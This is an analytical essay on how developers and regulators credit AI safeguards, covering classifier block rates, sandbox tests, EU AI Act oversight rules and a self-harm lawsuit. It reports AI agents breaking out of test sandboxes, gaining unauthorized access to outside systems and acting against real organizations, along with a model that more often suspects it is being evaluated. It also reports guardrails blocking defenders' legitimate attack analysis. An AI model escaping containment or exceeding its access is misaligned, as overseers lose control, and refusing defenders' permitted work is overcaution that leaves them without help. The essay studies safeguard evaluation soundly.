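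Anthropic credits its classifiers when it decides who can use its strongest model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on that model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic says allow it to offer Fable to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to organizations that apply and are vetted.

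Outsiders have a harder time judging the evidence that Anthropic's classifiers deserve this credit. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are just as robust (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). A few months earlier, the company had cut an older version's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

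A fall in blocks can't confirm or refute the claim about robustness. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 requests a week, 950 dangerous and 9,050 harmless, and lets 50 dangerous ones through. A new version blocks 4,500. If it still catches the same 950 dangerous requests and blocks only 3,550 harmless ones, that would be a large improvement. If it catches only 500 dangerous requests and blocks 4,000 harmless ones, ten times as many dangerous requests get through. To show which happened, Anthropic would have to send both versions the same set of dangerous requests and publish the share that each one missed.

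Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also grades safeguards in words. It argues that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" if it comes from known types of misalignment or from types that appear only in some contexts, and "somewhat likely" to be if it comes from unknown misalignment that affects everything a model does. The report covers monitoring and sandboxing (confining a program so that it can't affect anything outside) in internal use, training and evaluations. It treats reversible and irreversible harm separately, which matters because some of the monitoring reviews a model's work only afterward, too late to stop an irreversible action.

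It is hard to know how much protection "likely" means. If it means four times in five, the safeguards fail one time in five when they are needed, which would not meet even the lowest integrity level for industrial safety equipment. That may be acceptable if Anthropic is right that they are very unlikely to be needed. The conclusion then depends mainly on the model's good behavior, with the safeguards as a modest second layer.

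Part of the evidence for that good behavior comes from a sandbox that Anthropic weakened on purpose. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. A model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping. At the lower rate, the real sandbox would have to block far fewer escape attempts. But compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated, and Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real settings harder to predict.

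Experience can lower the credit that an evaluation gives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Thezvi's post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* tentatively agrees with "low" for the following version but calls such assessments "a function of vibes". That criticism is a little harsh, given how many tests inform the assessments, but no published rule connects the test results to the rating.

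Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine internal use as well as public products, because a model can do harm that customers never see. They describe four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

### Three ways to lose a safeguard in July 2026

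The incidents behind Anthropic's revision happened during tests, in which companies and their partners deliberately give models dangerous tasks. Three sets of incidents came to light that July, and the safeguards failed differently in each.

| Who ran the test | What happened | Why the safeguard didn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | The isolation was in place, but the agents defeated it |
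| Anthropic | Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems | A misconfiguration had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet |
| AISI | Agents acted against real people and organizations, including the open-source project whose maintainer rejected the malicious code | AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers and allowed internet access |

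A list of safeguards made the day before would probably have included isolation for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's list would have been wrong, which someone could have discovered by trying to reach an outside website from the test environment. OpenAI's environment might have passed that check, and only a determined attempt to break out would have revealed the weakness. AISI did not need a test to learn that its classifiers were off.

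AISI had sensible reasons for both choices. According to OpenAI, AISI disabled the classifiers to measure the model's underlying ability and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work more as a human attacker would. Both choices were meant to measure realistically what the models could do, but together they removed two layers of protection. The remaining safeguard was mostly the prompt, which identified the networks in scope and named several systems out of scope.

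Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. His view is persuasive about the setup but doesn't explain the difference between the models. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models attempted the attacks, and switching off the classifiers allowed those attacks to go ahead.

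In a safety argument, a developer therefore can't count the public product's classifiers as protection during a test that runs without them. The developer has to estimate the risk of testing separately from the risk to customers.

Some repairs since then don't depend on a model's judgment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. AISI also ran Zero Energy with the internet off. It is easier to verify that a model has no internet connection than that it will restrain itself, although the Hugging Face attack shows that agents may find another way out.

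Safeguards also hindered the defenders. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Hugging Face staff ran into guardrails when they tried to analyze the attack with leading American models, so they turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. A request to explain an attack can look much like a request to carry one out. A count of blocked cyber requests would have recorded the defenders' questions as successes.

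### Safeguards that someone else has to switch on

Hugging Face could choose its own model because GLM 5.2 is open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run it on their own computers. The developer can train such a model to refuse, but a separate filter protects only those who install it.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has reported safety results for its open-weight model R1 both with and without its risk control system. Bowen and colleagues found no safety evaluation of R1 in July 2025, but the version of DeepSeek's paper that *Nature* published that September included one. DeepSeek rated the model alone as moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and considerably safer with the risk control system. Publishing both results lets readers see how much of the protection comes from that system. Somebody who downloads R1 gets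 only the safety of the model alone unless they add a filter.

Averaging the two ratings would be a mistake even if DeepSeek knew what share of users had a filter, because people with dangerous requests have the strongest reason to run the model without one. If 90% of all use goes through a filter but only 20% of dangerous requests do (both figures are invented), the filter can stop at most 20% of the dangerous requests. A cautious evaluator would give the published weights no credit for the filter and would credit a service for it only if the operator can show that it always runs.

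OpenAI applies stricter rules to users whom its systems know or predict to be under 18, and it gives parents tools to manage their children's use. The scores in the system card come from tests with the age protections already in place. Suppose that those protections prevent 95% of harmful answers and that the system recognizes 80% of teenagers. The protections then work in about 76% of cases, and the ordinary adult safeguards have to cover the rest. For the parents' tools, evaluators also need to know how many parents use them, which they can't learn by testing the model.

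### When the alarm goes off and people dispute what followed

A safeguard may detect a danger without leading to a helpful response. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm, but that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its protective measures in breach of its terms of use.

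These figures come from opposing sides in a lawsuit, but they show why counting activations isn't enough to judge a safeguard. The family's figure measures recognition, and they say nothing adequate followed. OpenAI's figure measures responses, and an evaluator who credited use might record more than 100 successes. Neither figure shows whether the response was sufficient for a person in growing danger. Repeated referrals could mean that the safeguard kept working, or that the first dozen had failed and something stronger was needed.

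OpenAI's current tests come somewhat closer to the problem. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which no single message reveals the danger, and also tested it with a safeguard that combines warning signs across conversations. These tests score how the model responds in the conversation. An evaluator would need separate staged cases to test whether a person should review a flag, how quickly, and whom they should contact.

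### What European rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Once the duties for these systems apply, providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure.

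Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly concerns the ability to intervene. It doesn't set a success rate for interventions or a time limit for the overseer to act. Other parts of the Act partly fill this gap by requiring providers to test their risk management measures and organizations that use a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The oversight requirement resembles the nuclear rule that credits a manual action only if a designated person is ready to take it, but the nuclear rule also requires that the action be virtually certain to succeed.

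Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that organizations can keep human oversight in name while losing the capacity to exercise it, for example because reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't measure how common this is. A regulator could still test for it by inserting known errors into a reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many the reviewer stops. The word "effectively" in Article 14 arguably gives the regulator grounds to ask for such evidence.

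In one case, the Act goes further and requires organizations to use the safeguard. If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, the organization generally may not act on the match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. Where this rule applies, acting without that confirmation is a violation even if the match is correct.

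The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to crediting safeguards for how they respond in tests. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories agree to use safeguards that withstand pressure such as jailbreaking, and to evaluate whether these work as planned and how easily someone could circumvent or deactivate them. The more a developer relies on a safeguard to argue that a risk is acceptable, the more thoroughly it has to test that safeguard. But developers define their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two developers with similar filters and the same test results could make different decisions about release.
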